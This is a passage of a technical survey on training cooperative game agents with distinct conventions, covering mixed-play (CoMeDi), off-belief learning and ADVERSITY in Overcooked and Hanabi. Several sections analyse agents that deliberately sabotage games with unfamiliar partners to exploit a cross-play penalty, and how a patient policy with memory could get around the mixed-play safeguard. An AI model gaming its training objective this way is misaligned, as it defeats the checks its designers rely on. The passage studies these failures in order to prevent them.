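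Recordings can reveal sabotage that nobody thought to count, such as blocking the plate dispenser, but they don't show why the agent did it. In Sarkar and colleagues' user study, waiting drew praise for one agent and criticism for another. A participant praised the plain self-play agent for waiting while they fetched the plate, saying that it "trusted me more than the others". The generalist trained with unprotected conventions was called "more lazy" because it held a plate and waited for the participant to cook.

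### Four hard cases

Sarkar and colleagues trained a generalist cook on conventions protected by mixed-play. In Cramped Room, it sometimes picked up an onion and waited for the human to fetch a plate. If the human didn't, the cook stood there indefinitely, even though it could have put down the onion and fetched the plate itself. None of the conventions it was trained on ever reached that situation in self-play.

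The generalist's waiting is brittleness, because it was trained only in self-play and nothing rewarded it for failing with a human. It would probably pass the replacement test too, since a partner from the right convention would bring the plate. If a policy trained by cross-play minimisation behaved the same way, a recording could not show whether the cause was brittleness or sabotage. A better check would be to retrain that policy without the cross-play penalty and see whether it still waits as often.

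A player teaching its partner a better convention may look like a saboteur for a while. Suppose two players have ten rounds together. Their existing convention scores 1 point per round, a better one scores 2, and any mismatch scores 0. One player uses the better convention from the start. If the partner switches to it after three rounds, the pair scores 14, compared with 10 under the old convention. If the partner never switches, the pair scores 0, as it would if one player were a saboteur.

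The teacher's incentive therefore depends on whether the partner can learn. Insisting on the better convention makes sense if the partner will probably switch soon, but it is pointless with a frozen policy. The teacher would satisfy good faith either way, since a partner that knew the better convention could take over at any point and earn 2 per round. The demand for a gradual loss of performance would count against the teacher. A tester would need a partner that adapts in order to tell a teacher from a saboteur.

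The rule that cross-play may fall only where self-play gains is ambiguous for a driver who keeps left among drivers who keep right, which seems the clearest case of incompatibility. Keeping left is no better than keeping right when everyone does it, so compared with joining the existing convention, it lowers cross-play without improving self-play, and the rule appears to forbid it. The rule makes sense only if the driver's own partner stays fixed. If that partner keeps left, moving to the right would cause a crash, so keeping left does improve self-play. The Hanabi researchers' standard might still exclude this driver, because the choice of side is arbitrary.

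The convention explains how the driver ends up facing an oncoming car, but not why the driver refuses to swerve when there is room and time. A driver who refuses is either brittle or a saboteur. The agents in STORM that picked up a matching coin show that agents with a different convention can still adjust.

People sometimes stop helping after a slight. For example, a cook whose partner keeps snatching onions from in front of them might put down their plate and watch. If only soup counts, the cook is sabotaging the game. But they may also care about being treated fairly, in which case the game's reward doesn't capture their whole incentive, and it is unclear whether their behavior is sabotage under Lauffer and colleagues' definition. If a considerate partner took over and the cook started helping again, the cook would pass the replacement test for good faith. With the original partner, the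 cook behaves much like a handshaking policy paired with an outsider. The practical difference is that the partner can avoid provoking the cook, or make amends, by behaving in a way that would also be sensible with other people.

### Whether to train with saboteurs

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* calls adapting to saboteurs a "non-goal" because saboteurs just play badly, without a meaningfully different strategy. Wang and colleagues likewise limit training in their theory to competent, non-adversarial teammates. Like Sarkar and colleagues, they don't expect agents to meet saboteurs, and they think training with saboteurs may needlessly make learning harder.

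Their experiments offer some support. One comparison method, Minimax Return, trains an agent with partners that only try to lower its score. It did worst of all the methods in Forced Coordination, an Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, and in a foraging game where both players must help to pick up each apple. It did surprisingly well in Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook has a separate area with everything needed to make soup. Wang and colleagues suggest that an adversarial partner has few ways to interfere there.

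These results don't show how the agents would cope with real saboteurs, since Wang and colleagues deliberately chose test partners that act in good faith. An agent trained with hostile partners might handle hostile partners better at test time, but this experiment could not detect that.

The case for including saboteurs is strongest where the agent can respond usefully to them. In Asymmetric Advantages, an agent whose partner has given up can carry on alone, and practice with such a partner would teach it when to stop waiting. A partner that withdraws after being blocked several times could also teach the agent to give way. Adding partners like these would make sense even if they fail some of the tests for sabotage.

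## Mixed-play: continuing in good faith from mixed states

A tester can check for good faith by pairing a policy with a stranger, bringing back its own partner partway through, and seeing whether the team recovers. Sarkar and colleagues build the same switch into training and reward the policy for what it does afterwards. They call this mixed-play, and it is the safeguard in their method, CoMeDi ("Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity").

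### How CoMeDi trains a convention

For each convention after the first, CoMeDi finds the most compatible earlier one and collects three batches of games: self-play, cross-play with that earlier convention, and mixed-play. A mixed-play episode runs as follows:

1. Pick a random move in the episode as the switch time.
2. Until the switch, choose at random, for each player and each move, whether the new policy or the existing convention supplies the action. Discard everything from this phase, including the rewards.
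3. From the switch onwards, let the new policy control both players, and record the rest of the game as if it had started there.

The first phase can leave the kitchen in an unusual state. For example, a cook may have started toward the onions under one convention, then turned back for a plate under the other. The policy receives no signal of the switch and must play as well as it can from the resulting state.

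Training maximises

J(new, new) − α · J(new, existing) + β · J_mix(new, existing),

where "existing" is the most compatible earlier convention and J_mix is the average reward recorded after the switch. Setting β to zero gives plain cross-play minimisation.

Sarkar and colleagues advise setting α first, with β at zero, by finding the smallest α beyond which further increases do little to raise the self-play score or lower the cross-play score. A larger α can destabilise training, because the updates that raise the self-play score conflict with those that lower the cross-play score. The designer then adjusts β until the mixed-play score is slightly below half the self-play score, their benchmark for a policy that continues smoothly after the switch. In their experience, α = 0.5 and β = 1 give reasonable policies in most games.

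### Why sabotage should stop paying

The case for mixed-play rests on four claims:

- Mixed-play reaches the states that cross-play reaches.
- In those states, the policy cannot tell whether it is in cross-play, where helping lowers the objective, or in mixed-play, where helping raises it.
- A policy that sabotages the game after a failed handshake will therefore sometimes do so with its own partner, and lose reward.
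- β is large enough for this loss to outweigh the gain from a lower cross-play score.

Plain cross-play minimisation weighs each action by one term for self-play and one for cross-play. Mixed-play adds a third term, β · P_mix(h) · Q_self(h, a), where P_mix(h) is the probability that history h arises in the recorded part of a mixed-play episode. This term uses the self-play reward because the new policy controls both players in that part.

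Now take a history that never arises in ordinary self-play, such as one in which the partner has ignored the plate. Sabotage at that point raises the objective only if

α · P_cross(h) · (reward lost with the outsider) > β · P_mix(h) · (reward lost with its own partner).

So whether mixed-play discourages sabotage depends on more than the size of β. Mixed-play can also fail because its episodes produce the situation too rarely, or because sabotage doesn't lower the policy's return once its own partner is back.

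### The threshold in the token game

Sarkar and colleagues don't calculate how large β has to be, but we can work it out for one simple case using the token game. In that game, the existing convention shows x and always works, while the saboteur shows y and spoils if its partner showed x.

Suppose the switch always comes just after the players show their tokens. Each token is equally likely to come from either convention, so the players see two y's a quarter of the time, two x's a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. The saboteur works after two y's. It can also work after two x's, because it never shows x in cross-play and so gains nothing by spoiling there. When the tokens differ, the player who showed y spoils, and the team earns nothing. The saboteur therefore averages 1/2 in mixed-play, while a sincere newcomer always earns 1.

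| Newcomer | Self-play | Cross-play | Mixed-play | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − α + β |
| Saboteur | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 + β/2 |

With mixed-play, the sincere newcomer wins when β is greater than 2α, whereas the saboteur won at every positive α without it. The suggested weights, α = 0.5 and β = 1, fall exactly on the threshold, where the two newcomers tie.

### Repeating the handshake every round

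The saboteur does much better if it can repeat its handshake. In an N-round version of the game, the players show tokens and then work or spoil in each round. Each successful round earns 1/N, so a perfect game still earns 1. The switch is equally likely to come after any of the 2N moves, including the last.

A saboteur may judge each round only by that round's tokens. If the switch comes between rounds, both players show y in the next round and the team works perfectly from then on. The saboteur loses a single round, worth 1/N, only when the switch falls between the tokens and the work and the tokens shown differ. The switch falls there half the time, and the tokens differ in half of those cases, so the saboteur's average loss in mixed-play is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/N = 1/(4N).

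In cross-play, the same saboteur still spoils every round and lowers the score from 1 to 0. Sincerity now wins only if β is greater than 4Nα. With one round, the threshold rises from 2α to 4α, because half the switches now come after the last move and leave nothing to record. With ten rounds and α = 0.5, β would have to exceed 20.

A saboteur fares worse if, after the first round in which it shows y and its partner shows x, it spoils every remaining round. In mixed-play, it usually keeps doing so after the switch to its own partner. With ten rounds, it loses about 0.415 of the game's reward on average, so β only has to exceed about 2.4α to deter it. Mixed-play is good at deterring sabotage that continues after the switch, but does little against a policy that checks its partner's identity again each time.

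Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this loophole in their discussion of limitations. Mixed-play relies on players losing some self-play reward when they re-establish a handshake. Cheap talk (signals that carry no penalty and aren't needed for the task) lets them repeat the handshake at every step without that loss. The researchers suggest removing such signals from the game or penalizing some signals more than others. In the token game, the penalty would have to be large, since sabotage can raise the objective by almost α.

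Following the tuning advice would not reveal this saboteur either. In the repeated game, a sincere player averages exactly 1/2 in mixed-play. With ten rounds, the saboteur averages 0.475, which is slightly below half its self-play score and so in the range recommended for tuning.

Few games come with free tokens, but players often have moments when a move does no harm. In Overcooked, a cook waiting for a pot to finish could step left and right without delaying the soup. The damage a repeated check could do there depends on how often such moments occur and how much of the game a cook can ruin between them.

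### What a policy with memory could still detect

Sarkar and colleagues use policies without memory, which respond only to the current observation. A policy with memory could exploit a difference between mixed-play and cross-play. In cross-play, all of the policy's past moves are its own, but in the first phase of mixed-play, about half come from the other convention, so its history may contain moves it would not have made.

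The partner's moves also differ, because in cross-play they all follow the existing convention, while in mixed-play a new draw determines the convention for each move. Suppose the two conventions call for different actions at each of the first five moves. The chance that a particular player follows its own convention on all five moves while its partner follows the other convention on all five is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. Mixed-play can produce every sequence that cross-play can, but long, consistent sequences are very rare.

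A patient saboteur could take advantage of this. Suppose that in a token game of 100 rounds, it shows y every time and works for the first five rounds whatever its partner does. If it showed y and its partner showed x in all five, it spoils the other 95, and its cross-play score falls from 1 to 0.05. In mixed-play, one of the two players sees that pattern in at most one episode in 512, so sincere play can beat sabotage only if β is more than 512 times α. The saboteur doesn't need free signals, because any regular difference between the conventions would do, such as which side of the kitchen the partner uses.

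Wiping the memory at the switch would make matters worse. The policy would then never practise continuing with memories of an outsider, so mixed-play would not penalise sabotage that depended on those memories. A designer could instead keep the memory and, in at least some episodes, draw each player's convention only once. The first phase would then often be ordinary cross-play, and the telltale pattern would become common in mixed-play too.

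### Four weights on the Balance Beam

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in Balance Beam, the two-turn game in which two players on a line of five spaces try to land on the same space. Landing together earns 1 point. Otherwise the players lose a fifth of a point for each space between them. Stepping off the line ends the game and subtracts 1 point for every turn remaining. The starting positions are random, and both players see the result of the first turn before making their second move.

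The first convention, from ordinary self-play, earned a perfect score of 2. It scored 1.368 with the handwritten partner that breaks ties to the right and 0.384 with the one that breaks them to the left. A useful second convention would therefore play well with the left-leaning partner. The researchers trained the second convention with α = 0.3 and four values of β.

| β | Self-play | Cross-play with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score | With left-leaning partner | With right-leaning partner |
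|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 | −0.656 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 | 0.160 |

Even the smallest weight stopped the players from stepping off the line. One likely reason is that stepping off lowers a policy's score more with its own partner than with an outsider. On the last turn, it can turn a possible +1 into −1 with its own partner, a loss of 2. With an outsider who would have landed one space away, it only turns −0.2 into −1, a loss of 0.8. At β = 0.25, the players still used the milder sabotage of choosing poor moves, but the perfect self-play score at β = 0.5 suggests they had stopped.

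At β = 1, the second convention followed the same path as the first in 24 per cent of the games. Sarkar and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection. They recommend β = 1 as a default and α = 0.5, but their best result came with both set lower.

Their figures also allow a comparison by nearest-neighbour score, the average that test partners achieve with their best match in the set. With only the first convention and the two handwritten partners, the score is 0.876. Adding the second convention raises it to 1.248 at β = 0, 1.320 at 0.25, 1.376 at 0.5 and 1.300 at 1. Mixed-play clearly helps, but even without it, the sabotaging second convention provides about three quarters of the best improvement.

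The test is small, with only 25 possible starting arrangements of the players, so 16 per cent would correspond to four arrangements and 24 per cent to six. Sarkar and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so it is hard to know whether 0.5 is reliably better than 0.25 or 1.

### Overcooked with people

For the study with 25 participants, Sarkar and colleagues trained eight conventions per kitchen with α = 0.5 and β = 1, another eight with β = 0, and a generalist on each set. They also trained a generalist on eight conventions from their version of ADAP, which rewards differences in actions, and a single agent by plain self-play. In each kitchen, participants played two rounds alone and then two with each agent, in random order. Everyone played in Cramped Room before Coordination Ring.

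| Agent | Dishes in Coordination Ring | Dishes in Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, conventions with mixed-play | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Generalist, conventions without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| Generalist, ADAP conventions | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Plain self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

The generalist trained with mixed-play beat every other agent in both kitchens (p < 0.001). In Coordination Ring, it also received the best ratings on every survey question. The evidence for its advantage over the practised human partner in that kitchen is weaker (p = 0.045), partly because a separate group played with that partner in person. One participant complained that the agent sometimes broke an established flow. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to its lack of memory, which lets it drift from a convention it had already settled on with the human.

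The gap between 2.48 and 3.68 may not measure the harm done by sabotage. The generalists learned by imitating recordings and playing with copies of themselves, so no partner ever sabotaged a game with them. Any harm must have come through the way the conventions behaved in self-play, for example through handshakes or poor moves.

The conventions also differed in skill. In Coordination Ring, those trained without mixed-play averaged between 2.75 and 4.56 dishes in self-play, and those trained with it averaged between 4.92 and 5.99. But the method trains the first convention of each set by ordinary self-play, without mixed-play or the penalty. If these ranges include the first conventions, as they should, then the mixed-play set started with a better convention for reasons unrelated to mixed-play. Luck in a single training run could account for some of the gap. In Cramped Room, the ranges overlap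 and the gap between the generalists was much smaller.

Mixed-play may also help by giving policies practice in a wider range of states, which has little to do with sabotage. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested wider practice without a cross-play penalty. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten whose self-play games began from saved states. Ten times during training, they collected these states by pairing up the agents, letting them play, and keeping every tenth state. Each agent trained only with copies of itself.

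In Coordination Ring, the change raised the average cross-play reward from 96 to 198 and the self-play reward from 214 to 269. In Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a long central counter, cross-play rose from 59 to 140. In Cramped Room, ordinary agents already scored 257 in cross-play, and the extra states made no real difference. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most cross-play failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar states rather than clashing conventions.

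Mixed-play produced a similar pattern with human partners, with a large gain in Coordination Ring and a small one in Cramped Room. Wider practice could have produced the gain by making the conventions better cooks in self-play, giving the generalist better recordings to imitate. Sarkar and colleagues' study could not separate this effect from that of reduced sabotage, because it did not include a generalist trained on conventions that practised from mixed states but had no incentive to fail with each other.

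They also tested their agents in five kitchens with two artificial partners, one from a method that trains a population of agents together and one trained with the help of human data. The generalist trained with mixed-play did better than the one trained without it in eight of the ten pairings, and slightly worse in the other two. In Forced Coordination with the population-trained partner, it delivered 0.37 dishes, while the generalist trained without mixed-play delivered 0.49. In Asymmetric Advantages with the partner trained with human data, the two delivered 2.94 and 3.16, and the plain self-play agent delivered 4.52.

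Both results reversed when the partner changed. The protected generalist delivered 1.56 dishes against 0.88 in Forced Coordination with the partner trained on human data, and 5.27 against 3.62 in Asymmetric Advantages with the population-trained partner. Sarkar and colleagues watched recordings of the best agents in these cases and suggest that the agents' conventions happened to match the partner's. With only two test partners, such a coincidence can easily decide the ranking.

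### Starting from real cross-play states

Loo and colleagues get unfamiliar starting states from real cross-play instead of drawing actions from both conventions. Their method stores games of self-play and cross-play, picks states from both stores, and uses a model of the game to simulate how play would continue from each one. Training raises the reward in simulations where the new policy controls both players, and lowers it in those where the new policy plays with an earlier partner. Some of the rewarded self-play starts from cross-play states, so an outsider's effect on the game is no longer a sign that the policy can sabotage without losing reward.

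A mixed-play episode provides one starting point and discards everything before it, whereas Loo and colleagues can restart a game from any stored state. They believe this explains why their agents rarely crossed the boundary in the rendezvous game. Apart from the first agent in each group, their agents ended about 1 per cent of their cross-play episodes early, compared with about 11 per cent for CoMeDi's agents and 67 per cent for LIPO's.

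The comparison isn't quite fair to CoMeDi. Loo and colleagues gave it a cross-play weight of 0.5 and a mixed-play weight of 0.25, but Sarkar and colleagues suggest a mixed-play weight of 1 with that cross-play weight. All the early endings came from the last two agents, at rates of 17.5 and 57 per cent. The game has only four landmarks, so these agents may have had no unused meeting place left, which would make sabotage the easiest way to lower cross-play scores further.

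In the rendezvous game, simple equations give the next state exactly. For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues reduce the amount of real play needed by training a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the game will continue. In each round of training, CoMeDi needs a batch of self-play, a batch of cross-play with every earlier partner to find the most compatible one, and a batch of mixed-play. For the eighth partner, that makes nine batches. LIPO needs eight, and the world-model method needs one, because it can reuse stored games and simulate the rest. But training the world model together with the first partner took 20 to 80 million steps, depending on the kitchen, while each later partner took 2 to 6 million.

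The world-model partners averaged 12.36 dishes in self-play and 0.42 in cross-play across the five kitchens, while CoMeDi's partners averaged 9.35 and 2.80. Loo and colleagues take the wider gap as evidence of diversity, but it looks suspicious in Asymmetric Advantages, where the world-model partners delivered 18.28 dishes in self-play and only 0.83 in cross-play. A cook in that kitchen has everything needed to make soup alone, so a clash of conventions should not stop nearly all deliveries. Brittleness or sabotage seems more likely. CoMeDi's partners delivered 11.23 dishes there in self-play and 6.80 in cross-play, which is closer to what honest cooks might achieve. Loo and colleagues measured sabotage only in the rendezvous game because they considered it too hard to define in more complex games.

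They also had 40 people each play 20 games with generalists trained on partners from LIPO, CoMeDi and the world-model method. All three generalists scored similarly. This counts against a large benefit from mixed-play, since LIPO has no safeguard against self-sabotage. Unlike the generalist in Sarkar and colleagues' study, these learned by playing with the partners and had memory, so they may have coped better with flawed partners.

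The results with artificial partners varied by layout. In Forced Coordination, the generalist trained with CoMeDi's partners averaged 5.01 dishes and the one trained with LIPO's averaged 2.21. In Coordination Ring, where mixed-play had made the largest difference with people in the earlier study, LIPO's generalist did better, averaging 4.48 dishes to CoMeDi's 3.02. Saboteurs may do the most harm to training in Forced Coordination, because a learner cannot score there if its partner does not help.

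Loo and colleagues also trained partners with memory, in a kitchen from OvercookedV2 where each cook sees only the neighbouring squares. The generalist trained on CoMeDi's partners earned an average reward of 13.27, compared with 13.55 for LIPO and 15.05 for the world-model method. They did not count sabotage in this kitchen, so it is unknown whether memory allowed CoMeDi's partners to get around the safeguard.

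### What mixed-play costs

The extra play is the smallest burden mixed-play adds, since it is only one batch per round of training, however many partners there are. Sarkar and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics card for each Overcooked configuration. But they had to train a separate network to estimate future reward for every ordered pair of conventions, so a set of eight needs 56 cross-play networks.

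Tuning is harder because the two weights depend on each other. The advice is to choose α while β is zero, which is when sabotage is most attractive. In the token game, any positive α brings cross-play down to zero through sabotage, so a designer might stop at a very small value. Once mixed-play made sabotage unprofitable, that α could be too weak to favour an honest convention over a copy of the existing one.

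Sarkar and colleagues also acknowledge that CoMeDi does not guarantee good policies, and Lauffer and colleagues later tested its agents and found that they still sabotaged each other. Even so, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses CoMeDi as one of four methods that supply trained partners for its benchmark, which tests whether agents can adapt to unfamiliar partners from the record of play alone.

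The loss of diversity follows from the objective. Suppose the existing convention scores S in self-play, and an honest alternative scores a little less, S′, and fails completely with the existing convention. Suppose also that every policy earns half its self-play score in mixed-play. A copy of the existing convention then has a value of S(1 − α + β/2), and the alternative has a value of S′(1 + β/2). Training favours the alternative only if

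S′/S > 1 − α/(1 + β/2).

With α = 0.5 and no mixed-play, an alternative convention has to be at least half as good as the existing one to survive training. With a mixed-play weight of β = 1, it has to be at least two thirds as good. The real threshold is probably higher, because mixed states are more familiar to a copy than to a policy that plays differently. Deterring the repeated handshake in ten rounds of the token game takes β = 20. At that weight, training would reject any convention more than about 5 per cent worse than the existing one, even if many people play that way.

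## Off-belief constraints: reinterpreting the past so that the partner cannot be identified

Mixed-play makes it hard for a player to infer from its history who its partner is. In games with hidden information, such as Hanabi, a designer can also change what the history implies about the hidden cards. Off-belief learning (OBL) does this to stop agents from developing private codes. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* introduces ADVERSITY, which builds on OBL to train partners that are incompatible with an existing policy but don't sabotage the game.

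### How a hint acquires a meaning

A hint that a card is green guarantees only its colour. Suppose a player receives this hint about one card at the start of a game and can see no other green cards. The deck has ten green cards, three of them 1s, and only a 1 is playable, so the card has a 30 per cent chance of being playable.

In self-play, the hint soon comes to mean more than that. Early in training, a policy's choices are partly accidental. Suppose it happens to give the green hint 60 per cent of the time when the card is a 1 and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. After the hint, the probability that the card is playable is

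(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56 per cent.

Playing the card now succeeds more often than it fails, so training strengthens that response. Training also strengthens the habit of saving green hints for playable cards, which makes playing the card succeed even more often. Eventually "green" means "play this card". If the initial accident had gone the other way, "green" might have come to mean "keep this card", and agents from two such training runs would misread each other.

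Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, break this loop by changing the situation in which training evaluates each move:

1. The policy in training, π₁, plays a real game, controlling both players.
2. At each move, a belief model draws a possible hand for the player whose turn it is. The draw fits what the player has seen, but assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, made all the earlier moves.
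3. A simulator swaps the real hand for the drawn one, applies the player's move, and lets π₁ choose the partner's reply.
4. The rewards from this imagined exchange, plus the estimated value of what follows, become the training target. Training ignores the real reward.

If π₀ moves at random, it is almost as likely to hint green when the card is a 4 as when it is a 1. The drawn card is then playable only 30 per cent of the time, even if the real hint always pointed to a playable card. Since playing it fails the other 70 per cent of the time, the player learns to wait for more information, and the other player gains nothing by reserving green hints for playable cards. A hint that a card is a 1 is still useful, because every 1 is playable at the start, whoever gave the hint. Hu and colleagues call such information grounded.

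In symbols, the value of action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = the average, over hidden states drawn from B_π₀(h), of the reward for a plus all later rewards when everyone plays π₁,

where B_π₀(h) is the distribution of hidden states that would follow if π₀ had produced h. The policy π₁ then favours actions with high values. It would not be enough to give an ordinary self-play agent the grounded probabilities as an extra input. Hu and colleagues point out that such agents would still develop conventions, and the input would lose its meaning.

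Using different policies for the past and the future lets players cooperate without a private code. Hu and colleagues show this in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or leave the game for 1 point. Self-play agents used the light as a code, so pairs from different runs scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Agents trained as best responses to a random partner left the game for 1 point, because a random Bob would ignore anything they showed him. Agents trained with off-belief learning (OBL) removed the barrier and earned 5 points with one another, even when they came from different runs.

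Hu and colleagues also prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁. Histories never repeat and the game has a bounded length, so one can calculate the values backwards from the end. Each value depends only on later values and on beliefs that training cannot change. In self-play, by contrast, the right beliefs and the right policy depend on each other, so there can be many self-consistent solutions.

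### Bringing conventions back one level at a time

A player that takes every hint literally misses useful inferences. Hu and colleagues recover some of these by repeating the procedure. The policy trained with random π₀ is level 1. Level 2 is then trained as if the level 1 policy had chosen the past actions, and so on. A level 2 player assumes a hint comes from someone who gives useful hints, so it can infer more than the hint's literal content.

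| Policy | Self-play | Play between separate training runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |

Other-play is an earlier method that stops agents from relying on interchangeable labels, such as Hanabi's colours. It matches off-belief learning (OBL) in self-play but does far worse when paired with Clone Bot, which was trained on human games.

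The green hint comes to mean "play this card" at higher levels. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied when OBL agents play cards that look risky on literal information alone. At level 1, 18.1 per cent of these plays came immediately after a colour hint about the card, compared with 40.4 per cent at level 5. If colour hints meant only what they literally state, 41.1 per cent of the level 5 plays that followed a colour hint should have failed, but only 0.8 per cent did.

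Unlike a self-play code, this convention develops in levels, each starting from what a useful hint would have implied at the level below, so separate runs tend to reach the same meaning. But plain OBL produces only one type of partner, and ADVERSITY is an attempt to produce others with the same method.

### ADVERSITY, move by move

ADVERSITY trains a new policy, the adversary, to be incompatible with a repulser. The adversary controls both players in the real game, as in OBL. Each time the adversary chooses an action, the method then randomly selects one of two imagined exchanges.

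With probability λ, the exchange is repulsive. The repulser's belief model draws the hidden hand, as if the repulser had made every earlier move. The simulator applies the adversary's action, the repulser replies, and training negates both rewards. If r and r′ are the rewards for the action and the reply, and γ is a discount on later rewards, the target is

−r − γr′ + γ²V_diff(next history).

With probability 1 − λ, the exchange is an ordinary OBL one. The hand comes from the belief model of the level below, the adversary replies to itself, and the target is

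r + γr′ + γ²V_diff(next history).

V_diff is the difference value function. It estimates the discounted sum of future rewards if, at every later move, the repulser might step in with probability λ for one exchange, during which rewards count negatively and the whole past is reinterpreted. Averaging the two targets gives the value of an action:

Q_diff(h, a) = (1 − λ) · E_below[r + γr′ + γ²V_diff] + λ · E_repulser[−r − γr′ + γ²V_diff].

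Unlike direct cross-play minimisation, ADVERSITY redraws the partner at every move, regardless of the history, so the adversary cannot infer from what it has seen whether the next rewards will count positively or negatively.

Suppose it plays a card that it knows to be unplayable, at an immediate cost of c. A hint has already ruled the card out, so both belief models agree that the play will fail. The objective changes by

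−(1 − λ)c + λc = −(1 − 2λ)c,

which is a loss whenever λ is below one half. Any later damage also counts against the adversary, because neither target negates the value of what follows.

The adversary benefits from actions that succeed under the beliefs of the level below and fail under the repulser's. In a made-up example, λ = 0.25 and the repulser hints ranks to mark playable cards. A card hinted green is playable with probability 0.8 according to the level below, but only 0.3 according to the repulser's belief model. If a successful play earns 1, playing this card is worth 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525. Playing a card hinted by rank, which is playable with probability 0.8 under both models, is worth 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. Training therefore pushes the adversary towards colour hints.

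Redrawing the partner does not prevent sabotage that works without recognising the partner. A habit that lowers the adversary's return by s with itself and by d with the repulser still increases the training objective if λd is greater than (1 − λ)s. The schedule for λ helps by reducing it to zero over the adversary's seven levels. It starts at 0.25 at level 1, falls to 0.17, 0.09 and 0.01, and is zero for the last three. With λ at zero, training no longer rewards failure with the repulser, so it gives the adversary no reason to choose a dominated action. The new conventions can survive because each level inherits its beliefs from the one below.

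### Histories the repulser would never produce

If a repulser never hints colours, a history that contains a colour hint has zero probability under it, so the distribution of the hidden hand given that history is undefined. The method still applies repulsion to such histories, with the same probability λ as everywhere else.

This works in practice because the belief model is a neural network that gives probabilities for any input. It draws ten hands, and training uses the first that doesn't contradict the known cards. Less than 1 per cent of the time, all ten are impossible and training skips the exchange. But a hand that passes this check may still be unlikely. After a green hint from the adversary, the network will usually draw a green card, as the rules require, but it extrapolates the odds of a 1 or a 4 from games in which the repulser did other things.

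If repulsion applied only to histories that the repulser could have produced, the adversary could open with one hint that the repulser never gives, then copy the repulser for the rest of the game without penalty. Applying repulsion to all histories keeps up the pressure to play differently, though part of that pressure then comes from the network's guesses.

### What the adversaries learned

The researchers trained three adversaries against each of four repulsers. On average, the results showed far less sabotage than direct minimisation produced, but they varied widely between runs.

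| Repulser | Average self-play score | Score of each adversary with the repulser | Scores between the three adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 24.22 | 2.18, 1.56, 2.07 | 24.04, 24.22, 23.99 |
| Color Bot | 24.03 | 3.53, 4.28, 1.12 | 8.67, 21.15, 2.97 |
| Clone Bot | 23.94 | 4.88, 10.62, 6.94 | 20.28, 22.24, 21.61 |
| OBL | 24.11 | 1.67, 20.00, 5.53 | 2.17, 8.86, 13.96 |

The adversaries lost almost no skill to repulsion, since all of them played about as well with their own copies as the best repulsers did. Repulsion was less reliable at making them incompatible. One of the three adversaries trained against OBL scored 20.00 with it, so that run largely failed to produce a different convention.

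A designer who already had an OBL agent would gain little from the three adversaries to Rank Bot, although they look like the clearest success. They consistently used colour hints to mark playable cards, and they could swap partners with almost no loss. But they also played well with both Color Bot and plain OBL, which already score 22.5 with each other. ADVERSITY had moved away from Rank Bot towards a convention that OBL, the method it builds on, tends to find anyway.

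Runs no longer agreed consistently when the repulser was OBL or Color Bot, where the adversaries had to leave that familiar convention. Two of the adversaries to Color Bot worked well together, but the third did not work well with either. No two adversaries to OBL fully agreed. The researchers treat agreement between runs as a sign that a policy is reasonable, and by that standard ADVERSITY did worst when it had to find a new convention.

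High agreement between runs is also limited evidence, because all the runs share the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle et al., 2026) examines how much coordination methods depend on implementation details.

The researchers compared playing styles by tabulating how often each action followed each possible action by the partner. OBL tends to answer a discard with another discard, whereas its adversaries use a discard as a signal to play. The adversaries therefore differ from OBL in more than which kind of hint they prefer.

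The paper does not test ADVERSITY with individual components removed. It compares the method only with direct cross-play minimisation, which keeps the same partner for a whole game, does not reinterpret the past, has no levels and never lowers the cross-play weight. Any of these differences could account for some of the improvement. In particular, the published adversaries come from the top level, after three levels of training in which nothing rewarded them for failing. A useful control would train a policy by direct minimisation and then gradually reduce its cross-play weight to zero.

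### When the belief model is wrong

OBL uses its belief model on games unlike those the model was trained on. At level 1, the model is trained on random play, which scores close to zero, but is used on games played by a policy that ends up scoring about 20. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu et al., 2022) measured how much this mismatch matters.

Cui and colleagues made Hanabi harder for the belief model by giving each team two lives instead of three, which shortens the random games the model learns from. In one version, training also had to use the first hand the model sampled, even if that hand was impossible. The share of sampled hands that were possible fell to about 83 per cent at level 1, and separately trained agents scored 16.71 together. When the researchers broadened the model's training, more than 99.5 per cent of its sampled hands were possible and the score rose to 21.15.

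The remedy takes half of the histories from the newer policy, but has the belief model redraw the hidden hand and the older policy make the next imagined move. The belief model thus trains on a wider range of situations, but still learns what the older policy's moves would imply about the hidden cards. If it trained directly on the newer policy's games, it would learn what that policy's moves imply instead. Cui and colleagues describe their remedy as a heuristic that may fail if the older policy is too far from familiar play.

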